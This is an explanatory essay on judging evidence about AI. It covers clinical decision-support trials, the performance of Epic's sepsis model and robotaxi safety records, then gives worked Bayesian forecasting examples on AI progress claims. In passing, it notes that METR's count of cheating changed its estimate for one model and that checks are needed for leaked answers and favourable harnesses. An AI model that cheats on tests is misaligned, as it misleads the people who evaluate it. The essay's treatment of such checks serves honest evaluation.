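Penda's results before GPT-4o are a useful baseline because they show how much a clinic can gain without a language model. In 2019 and 2020, Penda introduced simple reminders based on decision trees, along with other quality measures. Within a year, the share of care that followed guidelines rose from 40%, the national average, to over 90%, though the reminders covered only some common conditions.

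Reviewers disagreed about how safe the tool was. Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 cases from the first version, launched in February 2024, and found no harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians reviewed 1,469 records from the same version and judged 7.8% of the tool's responses potentially harmful. If that were the true rate, a team applying the same standard would have about a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding no harmful advice in 100 cases (0.922^100). The reviewers must have used different standards, or the tool had changed between the reviewed cases. In 67 of the 115 cases with potentially harmful advice, clinicians carried at least part of it into their final notes, although follow-up found no patient who had come to harm. In 118 other visits, the tool helped reduce a risk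 in the clinician's own notes.

### What happened to the patients

The strongest evidence on AI Consult comes from a randomised trial. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and dying. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had used AI decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

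Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU describes this as a "23% decrease in treatment failures", without mentioning that the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI.

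Adjustment can change the direction of the result because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI patients but only 9% of the control patients. Suppose that treatment normally fails for 1% of patients at one clinic and 3% at another, and that AI reduces both rates by a quarter. If 80% of the AI patients but only 40% of the control patients attend the second clinic, the overall failure rates are 1.95% with AI and 1.8% without it, so AI looks worse even though it helped at both clinics. Adjustment is therefore reasonable, but with only 196 failures to analyse, the result is too uncertain to show that AI reduced failures.

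The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The results give good reason to doubt an effect that large but can't rule out a smaller benefit. A co-author told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Clinicians with AI Consult again wrote better diagnoses and treatment plans. This didn't clearly help patients, perhaps partly because clinicians often didn't follow good advice. Expert reviewers rated 92% of a sample of red-alert responses as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of those cases, and the experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72%. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so a clinic with weaker care might benefit more. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world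 primary care trial* cautions that nobody yet knows whether the results apply in richer countries.

A simpler kind of AI has had a better result on deaths. The review of trials in internal medicine describes a study of 15,965 hospital patients in which software read each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For a randomly chosen group, the software warned the physician when it classed a patient as at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about one death fewer for every 143 patients. The reduction was mainly among patients the software had classed as high-risk, as one would expect if the warnings caused it.

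With about 8,000 patients in each group, the difference is roughly 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but another trial should try to replicate the result. The software only flagged patients to worry about, and physicians still had to decide how to treat them.

Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports another encouraging result. With an alert system that automatically calls a hospital's emergency team, calls to the team rose and deaths fell. This was an association, so other changes in care could have contributed to the fall in deaths.

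There is very little evidence on whether AI medical devices improve patients' health. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration, 34 had links to registered prospective trials. Researchers had tested only three for their effect on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

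### Epic's sepsis model on new patients

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that warned of sepsis to hundreds of US hospitals. In its fact sheet, Epic reported a 76% to 83% chance that the model would rate a patient with sepsis as higher risk than one without it.

In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, and it scored 0.63, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). The researchers excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted, because staff learn nothing new from them.

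The gap arose partly because the two sides defined sepsis differently. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but objects to its use of billing codes to identify sepsis. These codes can show that a patient had sepsis without showing when it began, and a warning is useful only if it comes early.

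Results from later tests varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations with scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A review reported by TechTarget found an average of 0.65. Malcom explains in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. A hospital therefore could not rely on the vendor's average or on another hospital's result.

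Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes two main changes. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients, and the model uses an international clinical definition of sepsis. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems.

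That is probably a real improvement, though its size is uncertain because the hospitals and methods differed from those in 2021. But the study also found that staff received a great many alerts, most of them false. This can happen even with a good model. If 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 80% of them and 15% of everyone else, it raises 40 correct alarms and about 143 false ones, so only 22% of its alarms are right. Whether patients benefit depends on whether nurses keep responding to alarms when most are false.

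### How to compare a driverless car with a human driver

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven, but the rates for human drivers and driverless cars are often based on counts of different things.

Under-reporting makes it hard to compare human drivers with robotaxis. Jacobs's *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* puts the human rate at one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one per 200,000 miles with an allowance for unreported crashes. On those figures, 60% of human crashes are never reported to the police. But robotaxi companies must report even minor incidents to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September 2026 report about a robotaxi that drove over a pothole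 in Dallas at 29 miles an hour. One rider claimed to have sought medical care. Few human drivers would report hitting a pothole as a crash.

Counting only crashes with an injury reduces this problem, because people report those more consistently. It also avoids counting a scraped bumper the same as a broken leg. The human baseline should come from similar roads too, since cars on motorways travel much faster than those in city centres but meet few pedestrians or junctions.

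### Waymo's results and the objections to them

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the most safety evidence of any robotaxi service. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two peer-reviewed comparisons by Waymo's researchers, Kusano and colleagues. In the first, Waymo's cars drove 7.1 million miles without a human driver and had 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human baseline and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. The second, from 2025, covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. It found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions, and a significant reduction in single-vehicle injury crashes.

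Insurance claims, which don't depend on whether anyone called the police, show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

Waymo's cars are newer and better equipped than the average person's, but this explains little of the difference in the insurance study. When the study compared Waymo with people driving recent cars that had modern safety features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

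Liability claims also depend on who was at fault. If a robotaxi brakes suddenly and the car behind hits it, the other driver's insurer may pay, in which case the claim doesn't count against Waymo. Police-reported crashes include such cases regardless of fault, which may be one reason why the reduction there is smaller, though still substantial at 55%.

Waymo's involvement in the research is a fair reason for caution, and the insurance work isn't fully separate from Waymo either. The reference list of *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) shows that Gode and Victor worked on both the first insurance study and Waymo's crash paper. But *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types among driverless and human-driven cars, and its results point in the same direction for junctions and single-vehicle crashes.

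Comparing only the mix of crash types can be misleading, however. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 100 crashes, 20 of them rear-end collisions, and driverless cars have 20 crashes, eight of them rear-end collisions. Rear-end collisions make up 40% of the driverless cars' crashes and only 20% of the human drivers', but the driverless cars have 60% fewer of them.

Waymo's cars still make mistakes that a careful person would not. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports that Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars in 2025 because a software fault caused them to hit chains, gates and other barriers. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under six, and the child had minor injuries. A human driver might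 have hit the child harder or avoided the collision, so a single case can't show whether Waymo's cars or people drive better.

### How many miles without a death

Fewer injuries don't guarantee fewer deaths, because fatal crashes may have different causes. Deaths are also much rarer. Let r be the human death rate per mile. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is safer, this chance must be no more than 5%:

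e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

Assume that people cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. The fleet then needs 3/0.000000012, or 250 million miles, without a single death. Each death raises the requirement:

| Deaths in the fleet's crashes | Miles needed to show a rate below the human one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |

Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of December 2025 and reached 200 million in February 2026. At that pace, it would have passed 250 million by about June. But if people driving on the same streets had half the assumed death rate, the threshold would double to 500 million miles without a death.

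Even a much safer fleet could easily miss the target. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the human rate, we would expect 0.6 deaths in 250 million miles, and the chance of no deaths would be only 55%. Human drivers have one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, so the same rule requires just 1.5 million miles for crashes. This is why Waymo could show fewer crashes years before anyone could show fewer deaths.

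### Tesla's promises and its record

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that the company's robotaxis would serve half of the US population by the end of 2025. According to Jacobs, when that date passed, Tesla ran the service only in Austin and, with human drivers, in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Austin cars carried a safety monitor who could intervene. Tesla then planned to enter seven more markets in the first half of 2026, and an analyst quoted by CBS News reported that the company expected to operate in half of the US states by the end of that year.

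The service did reach Dallas in 2026, but Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxi* cites a Reuters reporter there who needed nearly two hours for a trip that normally takes 20 minutes by car. A promise to "serve" a city could count as kept even if few people would choose to ride.

Tesla reported nine crashes in about 500,000 miles during its first months in Austin, or one per 55,000 miles. This is about nine times the police-reported human rate and 3.6 times the human rate adjusted for under-reporting, which is one per 200,000 miles. The adjusted comparison is fairer because the nine include a collision with an animal and one in a car park. Nine crashes is a small sample, but even the favourable end of the 95% confidence interval, about one crash per 120,000 miles, is worse than the adjusted human rate. The safety monitors may also have prevented other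 crashes.

Engadget reports that in two of the Tesla crashes, a remote operator had taken over the driving. One operator drove the car up a kerb into a metal fence. These crashes count against the service but not the AI's decisions, although in at least one case someone had asked for help because the AI was no longer driving well enough.

In September 2026, Tesla launched the Cybercab, a car built for driverless use. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) notes that it had eight crashes in its first two months. Calculating a crash rate would require the number of miles driven. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of the crashes happened in driverless service at about five miles an hour or less, while both crashes with injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver on board. The total of eight is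 therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the driverless service is.

Tesla also sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), which requires the owner to supervise the car, and promotes it as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. That comparison covers the software with a person supervising it, so it can't show how the software would perform alone. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more deadly crashes in which FSD or Tesla's older Autopilot was reportedly on. Redactions in the federal records make it hard to tell what part the software played.

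Motorhead (2026) argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that FSD's safety record is getting worse. The argument deserves some caution because Motorhead is a pseudonymous critic of Tesla. By Motorhead's count, crashes in which airbags deployed rose faster than miles driven, reaching 950 in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier.

The share of FSD's miles driven in cities also rose from 36% to 42%. If city driving had three times the crash rate of motorway driving, this shift would raise the overall rate by about 7% even if FSD drove as well as before. That increase is too small to explain a sharp deterioration, but Tesla would have to publish comparable crash rates for each type of road to show whether one occurred.

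### Whether either field is improving faster

On Microsoft's cases, o3 scored 29 points higher than GPT-4o, a large gain on the same test. Researchers haven't shown a similar gain for patients. Reviewers judged 7.8% of responses from AI Consult's first version unsafe or inappropriate, and about 4% of the second version's red-alert responses. The two reviews used different samples and rating scales, so the lower figure isn't evidence that the second version is safer.

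Trials are also slow compared with the pace of new model releases. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their patients between April and July 2025 and published in June 2026, by which time OpenAI had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6. At that pace, enrolling 139,000 people in a trial would take more than three years. Penda can put a new model into AI Consult without rebuilding the tool, so a trial could test the tool as it changes, but the result would be an average over several models.

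Waymo's case is different, because its cars already do better than human drivers on several measures. Its mileage grew eightfold between the two crash papers and then tripled by the end of 2025, but a fleet can grow without its software driving any better. To show a rate of improvement, Waymo would have to publish crash rates for successive software versions on the same kinds of road. A single average over 56.7 million miles combines old versions with new ones, and when the service expands to harder streets, its crash rate could rise even while the driving improves.

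## How a forecaster should weigh a claim

Few claims about AI have as much evidence behind them as Waymo's. A forecaster usually has to judge a claim before its trials are finished or even planned. She can start from how often similar claims have held up, then adjust for each new piece of evidence. How much she adjusts depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

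### Writing a question that an outsider can settle

Suppose a company announces that version 3 of its ward assistant helps doctors choose better treatments. The announcement sets no date by which it could prove wrong, and nobody outside the company has the job of judging it. But suppose also that a hospital network with no stake in the company is running a trial of version 3 with 2,000 patients. A forecaster could then ask:

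*In the network's trial, due to report by 30 June 2027, will doctors with version 3 choose the treatment that an independent panel prefers in at least 5 percentage points more cases than doctors without it?*

The forecaster should decide in advance how to handle awkward cases. If the network reports late, she might wait six months and then cancel the question. If the company replaces version 3 midway, she should count only the patients whose doctors used version 3. Without such rules, an enthusiast and a sceptic could read the same trial and both claim to have been right. The size of the gain matters too, because a hospital might not pay for an improvement of one point.

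Small differences in wording can change a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a large survey of AI experts. The median expert expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour only by 2116. The later date also requires employers to put the machines to work, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a 69-year gap. Even with the same definition, changing the framing of the question moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

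Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose observable triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. That trigger can't settle a forecast until someone defines "substantially" and measures the automation. Rodriguez reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work under human supervision by August 2026. Another company might classify the same work as assistance and report that AI did almost none of its research.

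An easier question would have been whether Anthropic would publicly state, by the end of 2026, that it had crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company first told investors that it might do so imminently. According to Rodriguez, it stated in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models. That settles the question about Anthropic's statement, but a forecaster would need a separate question and a different source to judge whether AI caused the acceleration.

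A question can also have a distant deadline. In 2010, Lee and his friend Ryan Avent made a bet about the future of driverless cars. The bet came due in March 2026, and Lee won.

### Setting a prior from similar claims

A prior is the probability a forecaster gives a claim before considering the new evidence. Suppose she finds 20 earlier claims by makers of hospital decision tools that outsiders later tested in trials, and six held up. Her prior for the claim about the ward assistant is then 30%.

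Twenty cases is a small sample, so six successes would not be very surprising if the true share were anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because researchers have never tested most medical AI devices for their effect on patients. If companies with weak products avoid trials, 30% is too high for a company chosen at random. She could look only at tools built on recent language models, which resemble the ward assistant more closely, but she might find just three or four.

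Given these problems, trying several priors is better than setting none, because someone without a prior usually ends up judging the claim by how impressive the announcement sounds.

### Updating on a press release and a test

Suppose the company would issue its press release with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. The second figure is high because a company can get a good result on its own test by luck or by choosing easy cases, and it will want to publicise that result too.

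With a prior of 30%, 300 of 1,000 claims like this one would be true and 700 would be false. If companies issue press releases for 270 of the true claims and 350 of the false ones, then 270 of the 620 publicised claims are true, or about 44%. The press release therefore raises the probability by 14 points.

A university hospital then tests version 3 on cases that the company has never seen. The assistant would pass with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Of the 620 publicised claims, 216 true ones and 35 false ones would pass. If the assistant passes, the probability that the claim is true is 216/251, or about 86%.

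The same calculation is shorter with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds are 30/70, or 0.43. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the press release and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for the test. Multiplying these three numbers gives odds of about 6.2 to 1, which is again a probability of 86%. The calculation assumes that among true claims, and separately among false ones, those with a press release are no more or less likely to pass the test.

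| Prior | After the press release | After the test as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 62% |
| 30% | 44% | 86% |
| 50% | 64% | 94% |

People who start 40 points apart end up 32 points apart after the test, so they may still disagree about whether to buy the assistant. A second good test would bring them much closer. If the assistant failed the university's test instead, the forecaster with the 30% prior would drop from 44% to 15%.

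The university's test is strong evidence mainly because a false claim would rarely pass it. If the company had already seen the cases, false claims might pass half the time. The likelihood ratio would then drop from 8 to 1.6, and a pass would raise the forecaster's probability that the claim is true from 44% to only 55%. Checks for leaked answers, cheating and favourable harnesses are useful because they make it harder for a false claim to pass.

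Striking evidence can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff said in a poll that they were working up to 12 times as fast, but that they put little effort into the poll. If they would have given a similar figure whether research had sped up 1.3-fold or twofold, the poll doesn't help a forecaster tell which happened.

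A forecaster can sometimes calculate a likelihood ratio from published results. In METR's second trial of AI coding tools (2026), returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Assuming the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, this result is about 2.5 times as probable if AI really saves 20% of the time as it is if AI saves nothing. That makes it slightly better evidence than the press release, even though it is not statistically significant.

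A mistake about how the data were collected can easily matter more than the statistics. METR estimated that AI cut task time by 4% for newly recruited programmers, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. By the same method, this result is about 60 times as likely if AI saves no time as if it saves 20%. But because programmers kept some tasks out of the trial, a small measured saving is quite likely even when the real one is large, so the true ratio is much closer to 1 than to 60.

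### Why ten articles count as one

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* and an ETV Bharat article have almost identical text because all three outlets used the same Associated Press story about METR's assessment of Anthropic. One of the few differences is Sam McCandlish's job title, which Scripps News gives as chief architect and NDTV as responsible scaling officer. Together, the three articles provide only one account of one METR assessment.

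Suppose ten outlets repeat the ward assistant's press release. They would have repeated it whether or not it was true, so once a forecaster knows about the press release, the articles have a likelihood ratio of 1 and she should stay at 44%. If she treated each article as a separate press release, she would multiply her odds by 1.8 ten times, or about 357-fold, and go from 30% to over 99%.

An article adds evidence if the reporter investigated the claim. Suppose a reporter who calls several hospitals would find a serious problem 20% of the time if the claim is false and 5% of the time if it is true. If she finds none, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2, and the probability that the claim is true rises from 44% to 48%.

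Overlap between sources is sometimes harder to spot. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's figure that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day. He assumed each line was as good as before, and all his models implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some colleagues disagreed. METR's November assessment also drew on Anthropic's code output, so treating the two estimates as fully separate evidence would count some of the same data twice.

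The economist Karthik Tadepalli provides more independent support. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced. His check is not entirely separate, because public scores come from many of the same models and benchmarks, but he is unlikely to have chosen a method that favoured a result he hoped to refute.

### When an expected result doesn't appear

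Silence is evidence against a claim if it is more likely when the claim is false. Suppose the company had promised to publish results from its customers' hospitals by September, and September passes without any. Delays are common, so the forecaster thinks this would happen 30% of the time even if the claim is true, and 70% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If the press release was her only other evidence, she should lower her estimate from 44% to 25%.

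If the company had never promised or published such results, its silence would be about equally likely either way, and she should stay at 44%. The US Air Force's AI planning experiments fall between these cases. The Air Force released speed and error figures for its 2025 rounds, but hardly any for the two in 2026. Analysing a larger experiment can take many months, so the lack of figures is so far only weak evidence of disappointing results. The evidence will be stronger if the figures are still missing in a year or two.

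Anthropic's redactions shouldn't count against METR's conclusion. McCandlish said Anthropic removed the details because they could show other companies how to go faster. A company would have more of these details to hide if AI were speeding up its research. METR had seen what Anthropic removed, and according to Rodriguez, METR says this evidence made it take the finding of a twofold speedup more seriously. Readers can't assign their own likelihood ratio to evidence they haven't seen, so they have to decide how far to trust METR's.

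Some claims report a success without the number of failures. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture about the unit distance problem. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the podcast he hosts for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin was unsure what to make of this because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it had spent on different open problems to get one success. A model that solves one of ten famous problems attempted is much more impressive than one that solves one of a thousand.

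### Extrapolating with several trends

To judge a claim about future progress, a forecaster needs a trend as well as a probability that today's results are real. Relying on one trend is risky. Wiblin calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew for five and a half months of 2026 at a rate equivalent to 8,400% a year, reaching an annualised $47 billion in May. If that growth had continued, its revenue would match world GDP in early 2028.

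Forecasters can keep several candidate trends and give more weight to those that have predicted well. METR's time horizons are a convenient example because they had two rival trends from the start, although *METR Time Horizons* notes that the faster one was at first based on only six data points.

Imagine a forecaster in August 2025, when GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of three hours. She gives equal weight to a doubling time of four months, a doubling time of seven months, and no further growth. In February 2026, METR estimates a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is two doublings in six months. She measures how far each trend missed in doublings, d, and multiplies its weight by

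e^(−d²/2)

before rescaling the weights to add up to 100%. This formula assumes a typical error of one doubling, which allows for noise in METR's estimate and for models that happen to fall above or below the trend.

| Trend | Forecast for February 2026 | Miss in doublings | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | 8.5 hours | 0.5 | 33% | 57% |
| Doubles every 7 months | 5.4 hours | 1.1 | 33% | 34% |
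| No growth | 3 hours | 2 | 33% | 9% |

The jump to 12 hours caused great excitement, but it favours the four-month trend over the seven-month one by a ratio of only 1.7, slightly less than the press release's 1.8. Lee and Todd also thought it was too early that spring to tell whether progress had sped up. Five independent results that each favoured the faster trend by 1.7 would be much more persuasive, with a combined ratio of 14.

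She can now forecast whether the leading horizon will exceed 50 hours a year later, in February 2027. The three trends predict 96, 39 and 12 hours. With the same typical error of one doubling, they give probabilities of 83%, 37% and 2%. The weighted average is

0.57 × 0.83 + 0.34 × 0.37 + 0.09 × 0.02 ≈ 0.60

A forecaster who used only the four-month trend would have said 83%. Her question also needs to specify how METR should count cheating, because the counting method made a huge difference to METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

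A trend's short-term success shouldn't decide how much weight it gets in a long-term forecast. A curve that is about to level off can look exponential for years, so a trend that predicted the last six months well may fail badly over the next six years. Wiblin expects that by 2030 AI companies will be using such a large share of the world's new computer chips that they can't keep increasing their training compute at today's rate. A forecaster who agrees should give slower trends more weight for 2032 than for 2027.

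### Forecasting test scores and real use separately

A forecaster who predicts a test score accurately can still be wrong about work if they assume the two will rise together. Naam criticizes the AI 2027 scenario, and forecasts that extend METR's chart, for relying on this assumption.

METR draws a similar distinction about its "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as a measure of when AI agents become more expensive than people. METR believes this measure is informative about what AI can do alone but shows very little about how much AI speeds up human researchers. Measuring that speedup would require a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI.

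An AI system's chance of success also varies among tasks at its 50% time horizon. METR's rule of thumb, as Wiblin explains it, is that the system always completes about a third of these tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. If it succeeds half the time on each task in the middle third, three attempts at every task would raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 63%, provided that someone can recognise a correct result. No number of attempts would raise the rate above about 67%, so an employer who needs all the tasks done would still need people for the rest.

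Scores and use call for two linked forecasts. Suppose our forecaster gives an 80% chance that version 4 of the ward assistant will beat version 3 by at least five points on the company's test. If it does, she gives a 30% chance that patients will recover measurably better within a year of its introduction, and if it doesn't, 10%. Her forecast for patients is

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26

The forecaster can be fairly confident of a better score and still think an improvement for patients unlikely. She gives patient improvement only a 30% chance because, although clinicians in Kenya wrote better treatment plans with AI, a large trial could not show that their patients did better.

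Evidence about messy work should mainly affect the second forecast. By July 2026, the bank balance of a San Francisco shop with an AI manager had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of rent. On AA-Briefcase, a new test that simulates a month of work in jobs such as product management, the leading model fully completed only about 3% of tasks. Wiblin thinks that models are clearly improving at such work, but that no existing test can show whether the gap between this and their performance on neatly specified tasks is narrowing. Naam believes the gap is growing. A forecaster should probably allow for either.

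### Scoring forecasts with the Brier score

Forecasting tournaments use the Brier score, which also works for a single claim. A lower score is better. If the ward assistant succeeds in the network's trial, a forecast of 86% scores (0.86 − 1)², or about 0.02. If it fails, the same forecast scores 0.86², or about 0.74.

Forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 86% can expect a score of 0.12 if she says so, 0.14 if she says 100% to sound confident, and 0.19 if she says 60% to seem cautious.

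A single question reveals little about skill, so scores are more useful as averages. Suppose four people forecast ten claims, of which three turn out to be true:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 90% for every claim | 0.57 |
| Sceptic | 5% for every claim | 0.27 |
| User of past rates | 30% for every claim | 0.21 |
| Investigator | 80%, 80% and 40% for the true claims; 10% for five false ones and 40% for the other two | 0.08 |

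The sceptic beats the enthusiast because most of the claims were false, but loses to someone who knew only the past rate. If seven of the ten claims had been true, the enthusiast would have scored 0.25 and the sceptic 0.63. A sceptic's good record from a period when products failed can therefore be a poor guide to how the sceptic will do once products work. The investigator does best because she can tell true claims from false ones, which none of the others tried to do.

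### Forecasts that were too low and too high

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. On this question the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84 (lower is better), while answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The same forecasters had also underestimated progress on other benchmarks, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation for the miss.

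Forecasters have not always been too cautious about benchmark scores. 80,000 Hours describes a study of predictions from the start of 2025, mostly by people who expected rapid progress. These forecasters overestimated some benchmark results and underestimated others, but were about right on average. They did much worse on revenue. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow two and a half times, to $16 billion, but it grew almost fivefold, to $30 billion.

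The AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, mostly erred in the other direction. It describes companies automating AI research and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Its original model had also failed to account for improvements getting harder to find as AI advances. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that correcting this made the group's forecasts one to two years later.

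In the AI 2027 scenario, AI doubles the pace of AI research in early 2027. If METR is right about Anthropic, that happened a few months earlier. A forecast can be too slow on research and too fast on benchmarks, so calling the whole scenario right or wrong loses most of what one could learn from it.

Forecasts have also been wrong about which abilities would improve. In early 2025, many people in the industry hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code would become good at other things, such as booking a flight or organising an event. According to Wiblin, it became clear during the year that this was happening less than they had hoped. Over the same year, forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, from July 2031 to November 2033.

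People can also declare a forecast wrong too early. Wiblin had predicted a renaissance in AI mathematics, and in July 2026 he noted that it hadn't arrived. By November, Rodriguez was reporting that AI had helped settle a problem that had been open for 87 years. Wiblin's prediction had no deadline or threshold, so nobody can say whether it was late or correct.

### Forecasters who changed their minds

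In January 2026, Wiblin thought that fully automated AI research would be shocking in 2027, imaginable in 2028 and plausible in 2029 or 2030. By July he had moved each of these forward by a year. He explained the change by going through the evidence item by item:

| Evidence from 2026 | Effect on Wiblin's forecast |
|---|---|
| Useful AI agents arrived about a year earlier than he expected | Sooner |
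| AI revenue grew even faster than he expected | Sooner |
| Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research | Sooner |
| Claude Mythos moved the frontier about three months ahead of schedule | Sooner |
| Longer reasoning cost less than he had thought | Sooner |
| An AI model disproved a mathematical conjecture | Unclear |
| Time horizons kept doubling every four months | None, as expected |
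| AI remained bad at messy real-world tasks | Later |

Although the time horizons were impressive, Wiblin was right not to change his forecast, because he had already expected them to double every four months. Someone who had expected a plateau should have changed their forecast a lot after seeing the same results.

Wiblin also withdrew part of an earlier argument. In January, he had claimed that most of the improvement in reasoning models came from giving them longer to think, and that this was becoming too expensive to continue. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then found that AI's cost on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of a person's cost. Models were producing much longer chains of reasoning mainly because they were attempting larger tasks. Wiblin accepted this but warned that it was one analysis of one benchmark.

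His list overlaps in places. Revenue grew quickly partly because agents became useful, so a forecaster who multiplied separate likelihood ratios for agents and revenue would count some of the evidence twice. 80,000 Hours also pointed out in February that steady progress can produce a burst of adoption once a product becomes worth using. Rapid revenue growth is therefore strong evidence that people find AI useful, but much weaker evidence that the technology is improving faster.

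METR's November assessment changed several more forecasts. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and considers superintelligence within one to two years much more likely. Another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, gives about a one in three chance that companies will build it within a year. These changes of mind are all responses to the same assessment, so they are not separate evidence for a fast timeline.

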